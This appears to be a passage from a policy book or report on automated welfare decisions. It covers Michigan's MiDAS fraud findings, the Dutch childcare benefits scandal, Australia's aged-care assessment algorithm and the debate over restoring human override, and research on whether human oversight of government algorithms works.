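A wrong flag does far more harm once the agency treats it as a finding and sends the person a bill. How much more depends on rules that have little to do with computing. The agency may make the person disprove the finding, or treat a failure to reply as an admission. It may start collecting before anyone has reviewed the case and add a penalty larger than the sum in dispute. Michigan's unemployment agency did all of these things between 2013 and 2015.

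### Making the claimant disprove fraud

Someone who applies for a benefit normally has to show that she qualifies, which is reasonable because she knows her own circumstances and the agency does not. But an agency that demands money back years later is accusing her of something, and she may have thrown away her payslips long ago. If the evidence is gone, whoever has the burden of proof loses. When that burden falls on the claimant, as it also did under Robodebt, she can end up owing money simply because records are missing.

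In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS to find and decide fraud cases. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how this rules-based algorithm compared the benefits a person had received with the wages that employers reported for each quarter. The agency asked employers to break the wages down by week. If they did not, the software spread the quarterly total evenly over 13 weeks, much as Robodebt spread a year's income over 26 fortnights. One claimant, Khadija Cole, received a notice that listed wages of $733.45 for each of 13 weeks in a row.

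Under Michigan law, fraud requires an overpayment that the claimant caused by an intentional false statement or omission, so a conflict between two records is not fraud. MiDAS could not determine what anyone had intended, so it sent out a questionnaire. The first question was whether the claimant had intentionally given false information. The second was why they believed they were entitled to benefits, with eight possible answers. Anyone who chose "I needed the money" got a finding of fraud, even if they had answered no to the first question. So did anyone who answered that another person had filed the claim for them.

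The agency then sent two notices with the same title and form number, often under different case numbers. One gave the reason for the overpayment. The other accused the claimant of misleading the agency but did not explain why the agency thought the claimant had done so intentionally. Innocent claimants had to rebut a claim about their intent without knowing the evidence for it.

### Treating silence as an admission

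Many people never answered the questionnaire. They had 10 days to reply if they dealt with the agency online, or 14 if they used the post. If they missed the deadline, the software recorded that they had knowingly deceived the agency. Federal officials examined a set of MiDAS fraud findings and found that most came from unreturned questionnaires.

MiDAS searched claims from the previous six years, so a deadline that might have been fair for current claimants also applied to people who had found work and had little reason to check an old benefits account. Those who had chosen electronic letters got an email that asked them to log in but didn't mention fraud. When the post office returned a letter as undeliverable, the agency kept using the same address.

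In October 2014 the agency sent a questionnaire to Michelle Davison's old address in Flint, and a later letter to that address came back. In December she phoned and gave her new address, a homeless shelter. The agency did not resend the questionnaire. Two weeks later it found that she had committed fraud and billed her for $6,222 plus a $740 penalty. She won a late appeal in 2017.

Other people were partly responsible for not replying. Patti Jo Cahoo admitted that she regularly deleted the agency's emails, and somebody had opened her online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding. Her carelessness might justify ruling on the overpayment without her reply, but it is very weak evidence that she lied to get the money.

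### Collecting the money, with a fourfold penalty

A claimant had 30 days to protest. If they did not, the agency demanded payment, then took their tax refunds and, if those did not cover the debt, part of their wages.

Protesting in time did not always stop this. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes the case of Grant Bauserman, who had claimed benefits for about six months after leaving a manufacturing job. In December 2014 the agency accused him of fraud and billed him $19,910. He protested online within the deadline, but the state's hearings office sent his case back to the agency. In June 2015, with the protest still unresolved, the agency took his tax refund. He had been eligible for the benefits, and after the agency eventually looked at the information he had sent, it declared its findings void in September and returned the money.

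The penalty made up most of a typical bill. Cahoo's alleged overpayment was $7,095 and her penalty was four times that, $28,380, so the agency sought $35,475. Interest then accrued at 1 percent a month. The penalty multipliers came from state law, not the software, so an examiner working with paper files would have used the same ones. The House Fiscal Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency (UIA) Revisions* (2017), an analysis for state legislators, sets out the statute then in force, which allowed a penalty of twice the sum for amounts under $500 and four times for larger ones.

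Penalties this large may deter deliberate fraud, but they also multiply the cost of each mistake. Kohl reports in *Automated Stategraft* that the state's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year. In 2017, legislators reduced the penalty for a first offence to the amount of the fraud and delayed interest on ordinary overpayments by a year.

### How many of the findings were wrong

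The agency stopped deciding fraud automatically in August 2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases, and that the state had re-examined some of them and found that 93 percent were wrong. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reported that the state had re-examined 22,427 cases, of which 20,965 were not fraud. The 93 percent figure covers less than half of the flagged cases, and the complete review produced a lower figure, though many writers have since given 93 percent as the system's error rate.

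The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the results for all 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed.

| How the agency first decided the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | about 70% |

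Only another 4,955 cases, about 7 percent of the total, had gone through appeal. Without the review, most of the wrong findings would have stood.

A person could still owe money after a reversal. The agency said that in most of these cases, claimants had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to deceive anyone. Someone overpaid $1,000 by mistake still owed the $1,000, but not the $4,000 penalty. The reviewers also reversed every finding that rested on an unanswered questionnaire, so some reversals reflect that new rule more than any new evidence that the claimant was innocent. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

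Kohl, who used to represent claimants, wrote in 2024 that the agency was still collecting from some people who had missed the 30-day deadline, because it considered those findings final.

### What the Michigan courts decided

Bauserman and others sued the agency in September 2015. The state argued that they had sued too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six-month time limit began when the agency first took someone's property. The ruling let Bauserman continue but reduced the number of people who could receive compensation.

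In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court decided, by four votes to three, that people can sue the state for money when it violates their right to due process under the state constitution, if they have no other adequate remedy. Appeals under the unemployment law were not adequate because they dealt with entitlement to benefits, while the claimants were complaining about how the agency had taken their property. Two of the three dissenting judges thought that only the legislature could create such a claim. The third would have kept an older test and denied these claimants damages under it. The court had to assume at this stage that the claimants' allegations were true, and the case never went to trial. The state settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). More than 3,000 people were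 due to receive money, according to Bloomberg Law's *Triple Payouts Approved for Jobless Claims Stripped by Faulty AI* (2024).

Claimants did worse in the federal courts. The district judge saw strong evidence that MiDAS's procedures fell short of basic due process, but found the claimants' experiences too varied for a single class action. An appeals court then dismissed the claims against two of the agency's supervisors in 2023 (FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). It noted that the four remaining claimants had received notices and could have appealed months or years before the state took anything from them. The court held that no earlier case had made it clear to the supervisors that the notices were inadequate, without deciding whether they were.

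### A €500 shortfall and a €10,000 debt

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, parents could owe a debt far out of proportion to their fault, even without a formal penalty. The tax authority pays parents an allowance in advance for part of their childcare costs, and parents pay the rest.

Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000 a year. Her allowance is €10,000, so she should contribute €2,000, but she can pay only €1,500. The tax authority held that a parent who could not prove she had paid the full cost had no right to any allowance. It would therefore demand all €10,000, which is 20 times the €500 she had failed to pay, and the money would already have gone to the childcare provider. If the allowance had fallen in proportion to the costs paid, she would have kept 11,500 ÷ 12,000 of it, or €9,583, and owed €417.

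For years, the Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, accepted the tax authority's interpretation. It also held that officials had to reclaim the full sum and could not reduce it because of hardship. A parent could prove that most of the money had gone to childcare and still lose, because the judges considered the evidence legally irrelevant. On 23 October 2019 the Council reversed both positions. It ruled that officials could calculate the allowance in proportion to the costs a parent had paid, and that they had to weigh the effects of reclaiming it. The relevant wording of the statute had not changed, so it had not required the earlier result. The Council later reviewed its own conduct and conceded that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long. Parliament has since changed the law on hardship.

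### How officials chose the parents

In 2013 Dutch news programmes reported that gangs were bringing Bulgarians to the Netherlands to collect allowances fraudulently. Politicians demanded action, and the government expected the money recovered to cover the extra spending on fraud checks. The tax authority set up a team to look for anyone who helped others claim falsely, including childminding agencies.

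When the team suspected an agency, it treated the parents who used it as a group. In 2014 it stopped the allowances of parents who had used one agency in Eindhoven, before establishing that each of them had done anything wrong. The National Ombudsman reported in 2017 that the treatment of 232 of these families had been disproportionately harsh. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, quotes a criticism that officials had assumed from the start that 80 percent of recipients were fraudsters. Even if that had been true of a particular agency, one family in five would have lost its allowance despite doing nothing wrong.

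Parents had to prove their innocence, but could not find out what evidence was missing from their files. Officials also labelled some parents intentional or grossly negligent offenders, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan. Gilman cites research that found the government could not show wrongful intent in 94 percent of cases. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in an internal memo that the authority had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice.

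Separately from this team, the tax authority began using a machine-learning model in 2013 to score applications for risk. Staff then checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Nationality is partly relevant to eligibility, because certain foreign parents need a residence permit to qualify, but the tax authority could have checked the permit itself. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority.

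According to a figure Gilman cites, people of foreign descent were about three and a half times as likely to be identified for fraud. The figure does not isolate the model's effect, because officials also used nationality in their own searches for organised fraud.

### Resignation and compensation

A parliamentary committee's December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers and officials. The government resigned in January 2021, but Mark Rutte stayed on as caretaker prime minister and won the election two months later. More than 1,600 children of affected parents had gone into care, a count that includes any who would have gone into care anyway.

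The government had promised every recognised victim at least €30,000 after a light initial check, so that parents would not have to prove each loss first. More than 69,000 people applied, and officials had assessed all of their applications by the end of 2025, according to a minister's letter on the Dutch government's publications website (Officiële Bekendmakingen). Government answers published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026) give an average payment of about €40,400 and a total of just over €1.7 billion, which implies about 42,000 recognised victims.

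Some of the compensated parents may not have been victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources estimated that officials had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. At €30,000 each, that would be at least €600 million. The ministry is not asking for the money back. NRC also found that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about these mistakes, and that the mistakes had delayed help for people the state had wronged. A light check spares victims from having to prove their case again, but it also means that more people who were not wronged receive compensation.

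Parents with greater losses can claim more. Palmen, now the junior minister responsible for compensation, wants all of them to have an offer by the end of 2027. A foundation that handles many of these claims completes about 300 a month but would need to complete at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). The total budget is approaching €12 billion (NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*). The budget may have to grow, because a court in The Hague has held the state liable for harm to an affected parent's children. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the government about that ruling on 3 December (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

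### Would a manual system have done the same?

Some people regard both scandals as policy failures that would have happened without computers. The causes were different in the two countries.

| | Michigan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the bill | Statute | Officials' reading of the statute, which judges accepted |
| Who came under suspicion | Mostly software, sometimes an employer's complaint | Officials, and a risk model |
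| Finding of bad intent | Rules the agency wrote, applied by software or staff | Officials |
| Pressure to find fraud | Agency managers and their consultants | Politicians and a target for recovered money |

The Dutch evidence largely supports the claim. A team of officials stopped the Eindhoven parents' allowances, and the all-or-nothing rule can be applied without a computer. The risk model influenced whose applications staff checked, and its use of nationality was wrong in itself. But a parent it selected would have faced a much smaller repayment demand if officials and judges had read the law in 2010 as the Council of State did in 2019.

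In Michigan, too, people made many of the same mistakes. The state reversed 44 percent of the fraud findings in which an investigator had been involved. Staff could decide fraud cases themselves, using the same if-then rules as the software. An examiner swore that he had decided Davison's case, and a manager had approved it. Gilman writes that no human was involved in the fraud findings, but the claimants in the federal case dropped that argument after seeing the agency's records.

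The 85 percent reversal rate for computer-only findings suggests, but does not prove, that the software made matters worse. The agency did not assign cases at random and may have sent investigators the ones where fraud was more likely. It is also hard to tell which cases the computer decided. The agency once estimated that only 14.8 percent of the findings might have been fully automatic, as claimants' lawyers used the term, but its final review attributed 64 percent to the computer program.

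The reason for buying the software is better evidence against the claim. A consulting firm recommended automation to change an office culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud", because employees thought the result was too harsh on claimants. These employees knew what a fourfold penalty would do to an unemployed person, and their reluctance had limited how often the state imposed one. The agency also laid off about a third of its staff when it introduced MiDAS. According to Kohl, it then decided more fraud cases in two years than in either of the previous two decades. An office working by hand under the same statute would have sent equally large bills, but it could hardly have searched six years of old claims and sent tens of thousands of bills.

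Even with the automatic fraud decisions switched off, the agency again ordered people during the pandemic to repay benefits before it had dealt with their protests and appeals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024). In May 2025, a judge approved a $55 million settlement in the case, which affected more than 23,000 workers.

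## Whether an official can change the result

Michigan's managers wanted automation partly because their staff were reluctant to find people guilty of fraud. Australia's government has also taken a decision away from the people who meet claimants. An official still issues each decision, but since November 2025 the staff who assess older Australians for help at home have had to accept the level of care that an algorithm calculates, even if they think it is wrong.

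### How the algorithm sets a level of care

The programme, Support at Home, pays for services such as help with showering and dressing, so that older people can stay out of residential care. It has eight levels of ongoing support, each with a quarterly budget, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026).

An assessor visits or telephones the person and fills in a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool. This can take three hours in a complex case. The assessor can also use any of 11 standard clinical tests. The software uses the answers to assign the person one of the eight levels, place them in a more basic programme, or classify them as ineligible for ongoing help. A second official, the assessment delegate, checks that the assessor has completed the questionnaire properly and issues the decision.

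Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe a three-stage calculation. The software first assesses what the person can physically and mentally do, then how well they are already managing with the help they have. Finally, it adjusts for "compounding factors", which make one case more complex than others that look similar.

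The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls this a rules-based algorithm. The steps are fixed, but the third stage uses regression equations, according to an official's email from October 2025. These equations give each factor a numerical weight. Analysts normally estimate such weights from data, so people probably did not choose every number. The published rules set out the first two stages but not the equations.

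Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* reports that the algorithm's data included experts' judgements of how much support people would need. No study, it adds, has examined how well the tool's assessments predict the services people go on to use. At best, then, the algorithm reproduces an expert's judgement, but an expert who has just spent three hours with the person cannot correct it.

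Assessors can also type notes, but the algorithm does not use them. An assessor might write that a man can cook but leaves the gas on. The note can influence his support plan, which sets out how to spend his budget, but it cannot change the size of the budget.

### What the 2023 trial tested

The department often cites the 22,002 assessments it collected in a three-month trial that began in April 2023. It collected them as data for designing the levels. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would work alongside human funding decisions. It said its review did not cover whether the system could replace the human decision-maker. It also advised running such a system for a period without affecting anyone's funding, and urged the department not to rely on its opinion alone.

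The data were thinner than the total suggests. Assessors used the depression scale and both incontinence scales in fewer than 3 percent of cases, probably because most people did not need them. They also rarely used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to.

Taylor Fry understood that further testing would help to decide how far a person kept the final say. But officials told a Senate inquiry that the government had decided before its 2024–25 budget to remove assessors' power to override the result, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. An earlier trial, in 2022, had allowed overrides and used actors as the older people.

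In October 2025 the department prepared new instructions for assessors. Assessors could still override the software to recommend residential care or a short-term service, such as care for someone with three months or less to live, but they could not move a person from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing support. In draft answers to expected questions, officials wrote that assessors could not override the result for First Nations people, though they should consider tests designed for those communities.

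### The case for a consistent result

The department had good reasons to distrust the old system. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the senators that people with similar clinical needs had received very different amounts of care depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved 20 to 25 percent of home care packages at the highest level, but as many as 60 percent in some jurisdictions. Older or sicker populations could explain some of that gap, but a difference that large is hard to explain by need alone. Pugh also said that some people got more than they needed and that A$4 billion had built up unspent.

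The budget is fixed in advance, so money given to one person is not available to another. At the end of March 2026, about 100,000 people were waiting for an ongoing place. An assessor who raises the level of everyone she likes makes people she will never meet wait longer. Porter's point about favouritism therefore applies especially strongly here.

A uniform algorithm also makes errors easier to correct in bulk. Once the department knows that the algorithm underrates a condition, it can change the rule for everyone with that condition. The government did something like this in June 2026 for motor neurone disease, in the separate calculation that decides how soon a person gets care.

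But giving people with similar answers the same level does not ensure that the level is right. If the algorithm underestimates what people with dementia need, it will do so in both Perth and Sydney. Assessors also still have some influence over the answers, as the Arkansas nurses did, so some of the old variation may continue in how they score people.

### Dementia and the points for urgency

The Inspector-General of Aged Care, who monitors the aged care system, argues in a submission titled *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) that the algorithm gives too much weight to physical ability at the first stage. If a woman with dementia can shower and dress, the software steers her towards a lower level of support before it takes her memory into account, even though she may still need someone to make sure she does not scald herself.

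The Inspector-General based this criticism on the design of the rules and on accounts from families, providers and the press. These accounts can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. She also objected to telephone assessments, because older people often understate how much help they need and an assessor on the phone cannot see features of the home such as stairs. Pugh told the Senate inquiry that about 24 percent of assessments were done by telephone.

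The points system for urgency is easier to check because its rules are public. A person needs five points to count as urgent, four for high priority, and two or three for medium. Living alone and having a cognitive impairment earn one point each, and an urgent need for home support earns two.

A woman who lives alone with dementia and urgently needs home support therefore gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, which makes her a high priority but not an urgent one. To reach five points, she would also have to be homeless or at risk of it, be Aboriginal or a Torres Strait Islander, or have waited more than six months in a remote or small rural community. At the end of 2025, 129 of the 131,366 people in the queue counted as urgent.

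### What the reviews and the Ombudsman found

Someone who disagrees with the level has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. By the time of the Senate hearing, the department had received about 800 requests to review decisions by assessment organisations. It had finished 181 reviews and changed the decision in 24 of them, or 13 percent. According to later figures in Aged Care Guide, the department upheld 92 decisions, changed or cancelled 132, and found that 102 requests had no legal standing. People withdrew another 215.

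The department changed its decision in 59 percent of the 224 requests that ended in a ruling on the decision itself. If the earlier total of 181 included withdrawn requests, the two percentages are not comparable. Neither percentage is the algorithm's error rate, because people who are content with their level rarely ask for a review, and others may be too ill or tired to ask.

EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises the Ombudsman's report on the tool, published on 26 October 2026. The Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, had not adequately explained to the public how answers lead to results, and had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. One was to publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, explain them in plain language and give people a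 way to seek review. The other was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions.

The department had released information about the algorithm on 6 October. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. In its defence, the department cited the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had led it to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that both the tool and the law had changed since those trials and consultations.

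The Ombudsman's report is strong evidence that nobody near the case could correct a mistake and that outsiders could not check the method. The Ombudsman did not examine whether the levels were clinically right or how often people got a wrong one, so the report does not show whether the algorithm makes more mistakes than the assessors did.

### The Senate's bill and the government's alternative

The Senate had already voted on 2 July 2026 to restore the override, with only the governing Labor party opposed. The bill would let qualified assessors change a result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. HelloCare (2026) reports that decision notices would have to explain how assessors had used the tool, and that anyone assessed since November 2025 could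 ask for a new assessment.

An override that applies only to underestimates protects the people most at risk but raises costs. Suppose the algorithm places 100 people one level too low and another 100 one level too high. Assessors who correct only the first group make the results more accurate and the programme more expensive. The minister for aged care, Sam Rae, said the bill would cost between A$6 billion and A$11 billion and make people wait about five months longer. Egan (2026) called these claims unsubstantiated in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*.

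Rae offered a narrower option on the day of the vote. A delegate who thinks the tool has missed something could refer the case to the head of the department, who would have discretion to decide it. He expected this to help only a small number of people. The government now expects a review process for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of the levels and the priority rules, to be published in the first half of that year.

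The bill has not become law. Aged Care Insite reports that Labor moved to shut down debate on the bill after it left the Senate. The Ombudsman, like the Inspector-General, wants the override restored, and recommended a law letting delegates replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department "noted" this recommendation but did not accept it.

The government's route would send a difficult case to the head of the department, who has never met the person. The head could compare cases from the whole country, which no assessor can do, and would be harder to pressure. But they would know about the gas stove only if an assessor noticed it, wrote it down and persuaded a delegate to refer the case.

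### When an override reduces errors

The power to override an algorithm helps overall only if officials correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose an algorithm handles 1,000 cases, and officials reviewing them correct 60 percent of its mistakes but change 5 percent of its correct results to wrong ones.

| | Algorithm wrong in 10% of cases | Algorithm wrong in 4% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without an override | 100 | 40 |
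| Errors that officials miss | 40 | 16 |
| New errors by officials | 45 | 48 |
| Errors with an override | 85 | 64 |

The same officials improve the first algorithm's results and make the second's worse. Nobody has measured the Australian tool's error rate, so both sides in the Senate argued without the most useful number. A simple error rate would also treat all errors alike, though too little care can put someone in hospital, while slightly too much costs money.

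Researchers have studied how well officials do this task. One worry is automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice despite signs that it is wrong. Another is selective adherence, the tendency to follow the advice when it fits a stereotype and ignore it otherwise.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people received a prediction along with other information that cast doubt on it. People who were told that the prediction came from an algorithm did not follow it more often than people who were told that it came from a human expert. The second experiment, with 904 people, found the same. It also found that people were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whichever source it came from.

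In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants also deferred to the algorithm no more than to a human expert, and this time they showed no sign of selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal had made officials alert to discrimination. That is plausible but untested, and the effect may fade. The comparison with expert advice also leaves open whether people trust both the algorithm and the expert too much.

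Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) got a more discouraging result in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the European Commission's research centre. They asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with advice from either an AI system that discriminated or one designed to be fair. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

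### When child-welfare workers saw the wrong score

Participants in experiments like these see only the information researchers give them. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an accident allowed researchers to study officials who had information of their own. Workers there answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. Since 2016, a statistical model has used county records to give them a risk score from 1 to 20.

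For a time, a technical fault fed the model some incorrect data, so workers unknowingly saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores workers saw and with what the workers did.

The workers changed their decisions in response to the model after it was introduced, but they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This was probably because they had heard the call and could look up the family's history. If a caller described a serious injury and the score was low, the call would give the worker reason to doubt the score.

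This was an accident in one office, so it is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment. A score counted as "wrong" if it differed from what the model would have calculated with correct data, but the model can misjudge a family even with correct data. Workers may also be better at noticing a glitch than a bias that affects every score in the same way.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) covers four years of decisions in the same county. If the county had simply followed the algorithm, it would have investigated Black children more often than white children, with a gap of 20 percent. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 percent. The workers said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for what the model could not take into account. A smaller gap does not prove that the decisions were more accurate, and the findings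 on accuracy were mixed.

An experiment with a judge's real cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives another reason to keep a person in charge. Researchers decided at random whether the judge would see a risk assessment of a person who had just been arrested. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025) found that seeing the assessment did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, and that following it automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. Bail differs from benefits in many ways, but a judge, like the workers in Allegheny, has the power to disagree and information that the score leaves out.

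*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to help when people alone did better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI did better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used weaker systems than today's. If software outperforms officials on the facts in a file, officials will contribute mainly by supplying facts that the file lacks.

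### Green's objection to human oversight

Many governments now require a person to oversee automated decisions. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. They struggle to judge how good an algorithm's advice is and often override it when it is right, and requiring "meaningful" oversight does not give them the ability they lack.

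Green thinks the policies also do harm because they let agencies adopt faulty algorithms on the promise that somebody will catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the frontline worker, who had little control over the system. Green would require the agency to show first that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

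Support at Home partly fits this description. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administration actions* acknowledges that decisions on levels of ongoing home support are automated. Yet when Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for, an official called the role a check and balance. She said the assessor's decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers describe the person accurately. HMRC made a similar claim about its child benefit suspensions.

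The Allegheny findings are the best evidence against Green's claim about ability, since those workers did notice many wrong scores, but they do not address his claim about legitimacy. A county could cite its attentive workers as a reason not to fix the model, leaving them to make up for its faults indefinitely.

Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that, to succeed, an overseer needs enough power over the outcome, adequate access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. On this view, many of the failures Green describes come from badly designed jobs. Green could reply that agencies adopt software to save money and are unlikely to pay for jobs designed that well.

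His own remedy also has a gap, because approving a system in advance only deals with faults that somebody can predict. A legislature can reject an algorithm that underrates dementia, but it cannot know that one woman's husband can no longer lift her out of bed. Unusual cases like hers still need an official who can change the result.

### What an official needs in order to disagree

Officials need the authority to change the result itself. Egan reports that Australian delegates can now send a completed questionnaire back to the assessor if they find an error in it. This helps when the assessor ticked the wrong box, but not when the answers are all correct and the person's level is still too low. Most of the complaints about dementia are of the second kind.

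Lack of time can stop officials from overriding software, because agreeing with it is nearly always quicker. From 2014 Poland used a scoring program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change a person's group, but *AI Governance in the Public Sector* (Kuziemski and Misuraca, 2020) reports that they questioned fewer than 1 in 100 of the program's decisions. The reasons included a lack of time, fear of their supervisors' reaction and a belief that the program was objective. The low override rate was therefore at least partly due to pressure on staff, so it can't be taken as proof that the program was accurate.

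The official also needs information that did not come from the software. In Australia the assessor usually has it, but the delegate works from the completed questionnaire and usually lacks it. If only delegates could override, as the Ombudsman recommends, they would depend on assessors to describe what the questions missed. The typed notes that the algorithm does not use would then become useful, if delegates had time to read them.

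Penalties for overriding a result can be informal. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing planned to monitor overrides from 1 November 2025 as part of managing its contracts with the organisations that employ assessors. It promised to be supportive while they adjusted, but an organisation that wants its contract renewed has a reason to keep the number of overrides low.

Monitoring is still worthwhile because an assessor who raises every client's level should have to explain why. The same records can reveal faults in the software. If assessors across the country kept trying to raise the level for people with dementia, the department could treat this as a breach of its instructions or check whether the algorithm was wrong about dementia.

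## What people gain from being legible to the state

Australian officials defended their aged care algorithm by pointing out that people with the same needs had been getting different amounts of care. People in France made similar complaints before the Revolution, when the size of a bushel varied from place to place. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* describes how landlords collected dues in large baskets and paid wages in small ones. Villagers understood the local measures well, but the landlord controlled the basket. In 1789 many communities petitioned the king for uniform weights and measures. A standard bushel suited the tax collector, but it also let peasants prove that someone had cheated them.

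### Scott's critics and his concessions

The political scientist David Laitin admired Scott's book but objected in a 1999 review that its evidence was selective, because an author who can take cases from any country and any century will always find some that fit. Russell Hardin, another political scientist, thought collective farms failed because farmers had little reason to work hard on them. That would explain the failure even if planners had not ignored local knowledge.

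Many standard schemes have also worked. Health workers eradicated smallpox by 1980 with a uniform vaccine and a simple needle that people could quickly learn to use. A national pension based on recorded contributions pays people even if no local official knows or likes them.

Local judgement has sometimes been far worse than a rule. In 1960 Louisiana removed about 23,000 children, most of them Black, from a welfare programme because officials considered their homes unsuitable. Often the reason was that the mother had had a child outside marriage. The test relied on what officials knew, or thought they knew, about how these families lived.

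Scott concedes much of this. He praises the US Centers for Disease Control, where reports from a network of hospitals helped identify Legionnaires' disease and AIDS. Rinehart quotes him on the "great advantage" of a narrow view, which brings one part of a complicated reality into focus so that officials can measure it. But Scott also describes a map that Amsterdam's statistical office drew in 1941, under German occupation, showing where Jews lived. The city's good records of its residents made it easier for the occupiers to find and deport Jews.

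Scott's defenders can reply that he had to study disasters because he set out to explain how they happen. They can also point out that the smallpox campaign relied on villagers to report cases so that teams knew where to vaccinate. Both replies are fair, but neither shows how often standardisation goes wrong.

The same objection applies to the history of automated benefits. Courts and journalists investigate the systems that hurt people, so Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS cannot show how common such failures are. *The Automated State* (Engstrom, 2024) argues that automation can cure error, bias and inequity as well as cause them, and that critics keep returning to extreme cases such as MiDAS. Engstrom expects a success story for every horror story, but that expectation does not establish their frequency either.

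### Benefits that arrive without an application

The historian Simon Szreter argues in *The Right of Registration* (2007) that people can use official records for their own purposes. English parishes began to register baptisms, marriages and burials in 1538. People later used the entries to prove they were entitled to an inheritance or poor relief. An entry was valuable because English law gave poor people a claim to relief. Without that claim, registration would mainly have helped the authorities.

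If the state already has the right records, it can pay people who have not applied. New Zealand's Winter Energy Payment helps pensioners and people on certain benefits to heat their homes. The Ministry of Social Development's *Automated decision making in the welfare system* reports that software grants the payment, and that more than 900,000 people were receiving it in June 2022. Granting it by hand would take about 600 full-time staff eight weeks, though the decision requires hardly any judgement. The ministry also cites research in which some young Māori mothers described applying in person as stressful and stigmatising.

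Automatic payment depends on what the state has recorded. In Britain, some low-income households used to apply to their energy supplier for a rebate called the Warm Home Discount. Scotland kept the application process after the scheme changed elsewhere because it lacked equivalent data, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Evaluation of the Warm Home Discount scheme 2022-23 to 2023-24*.

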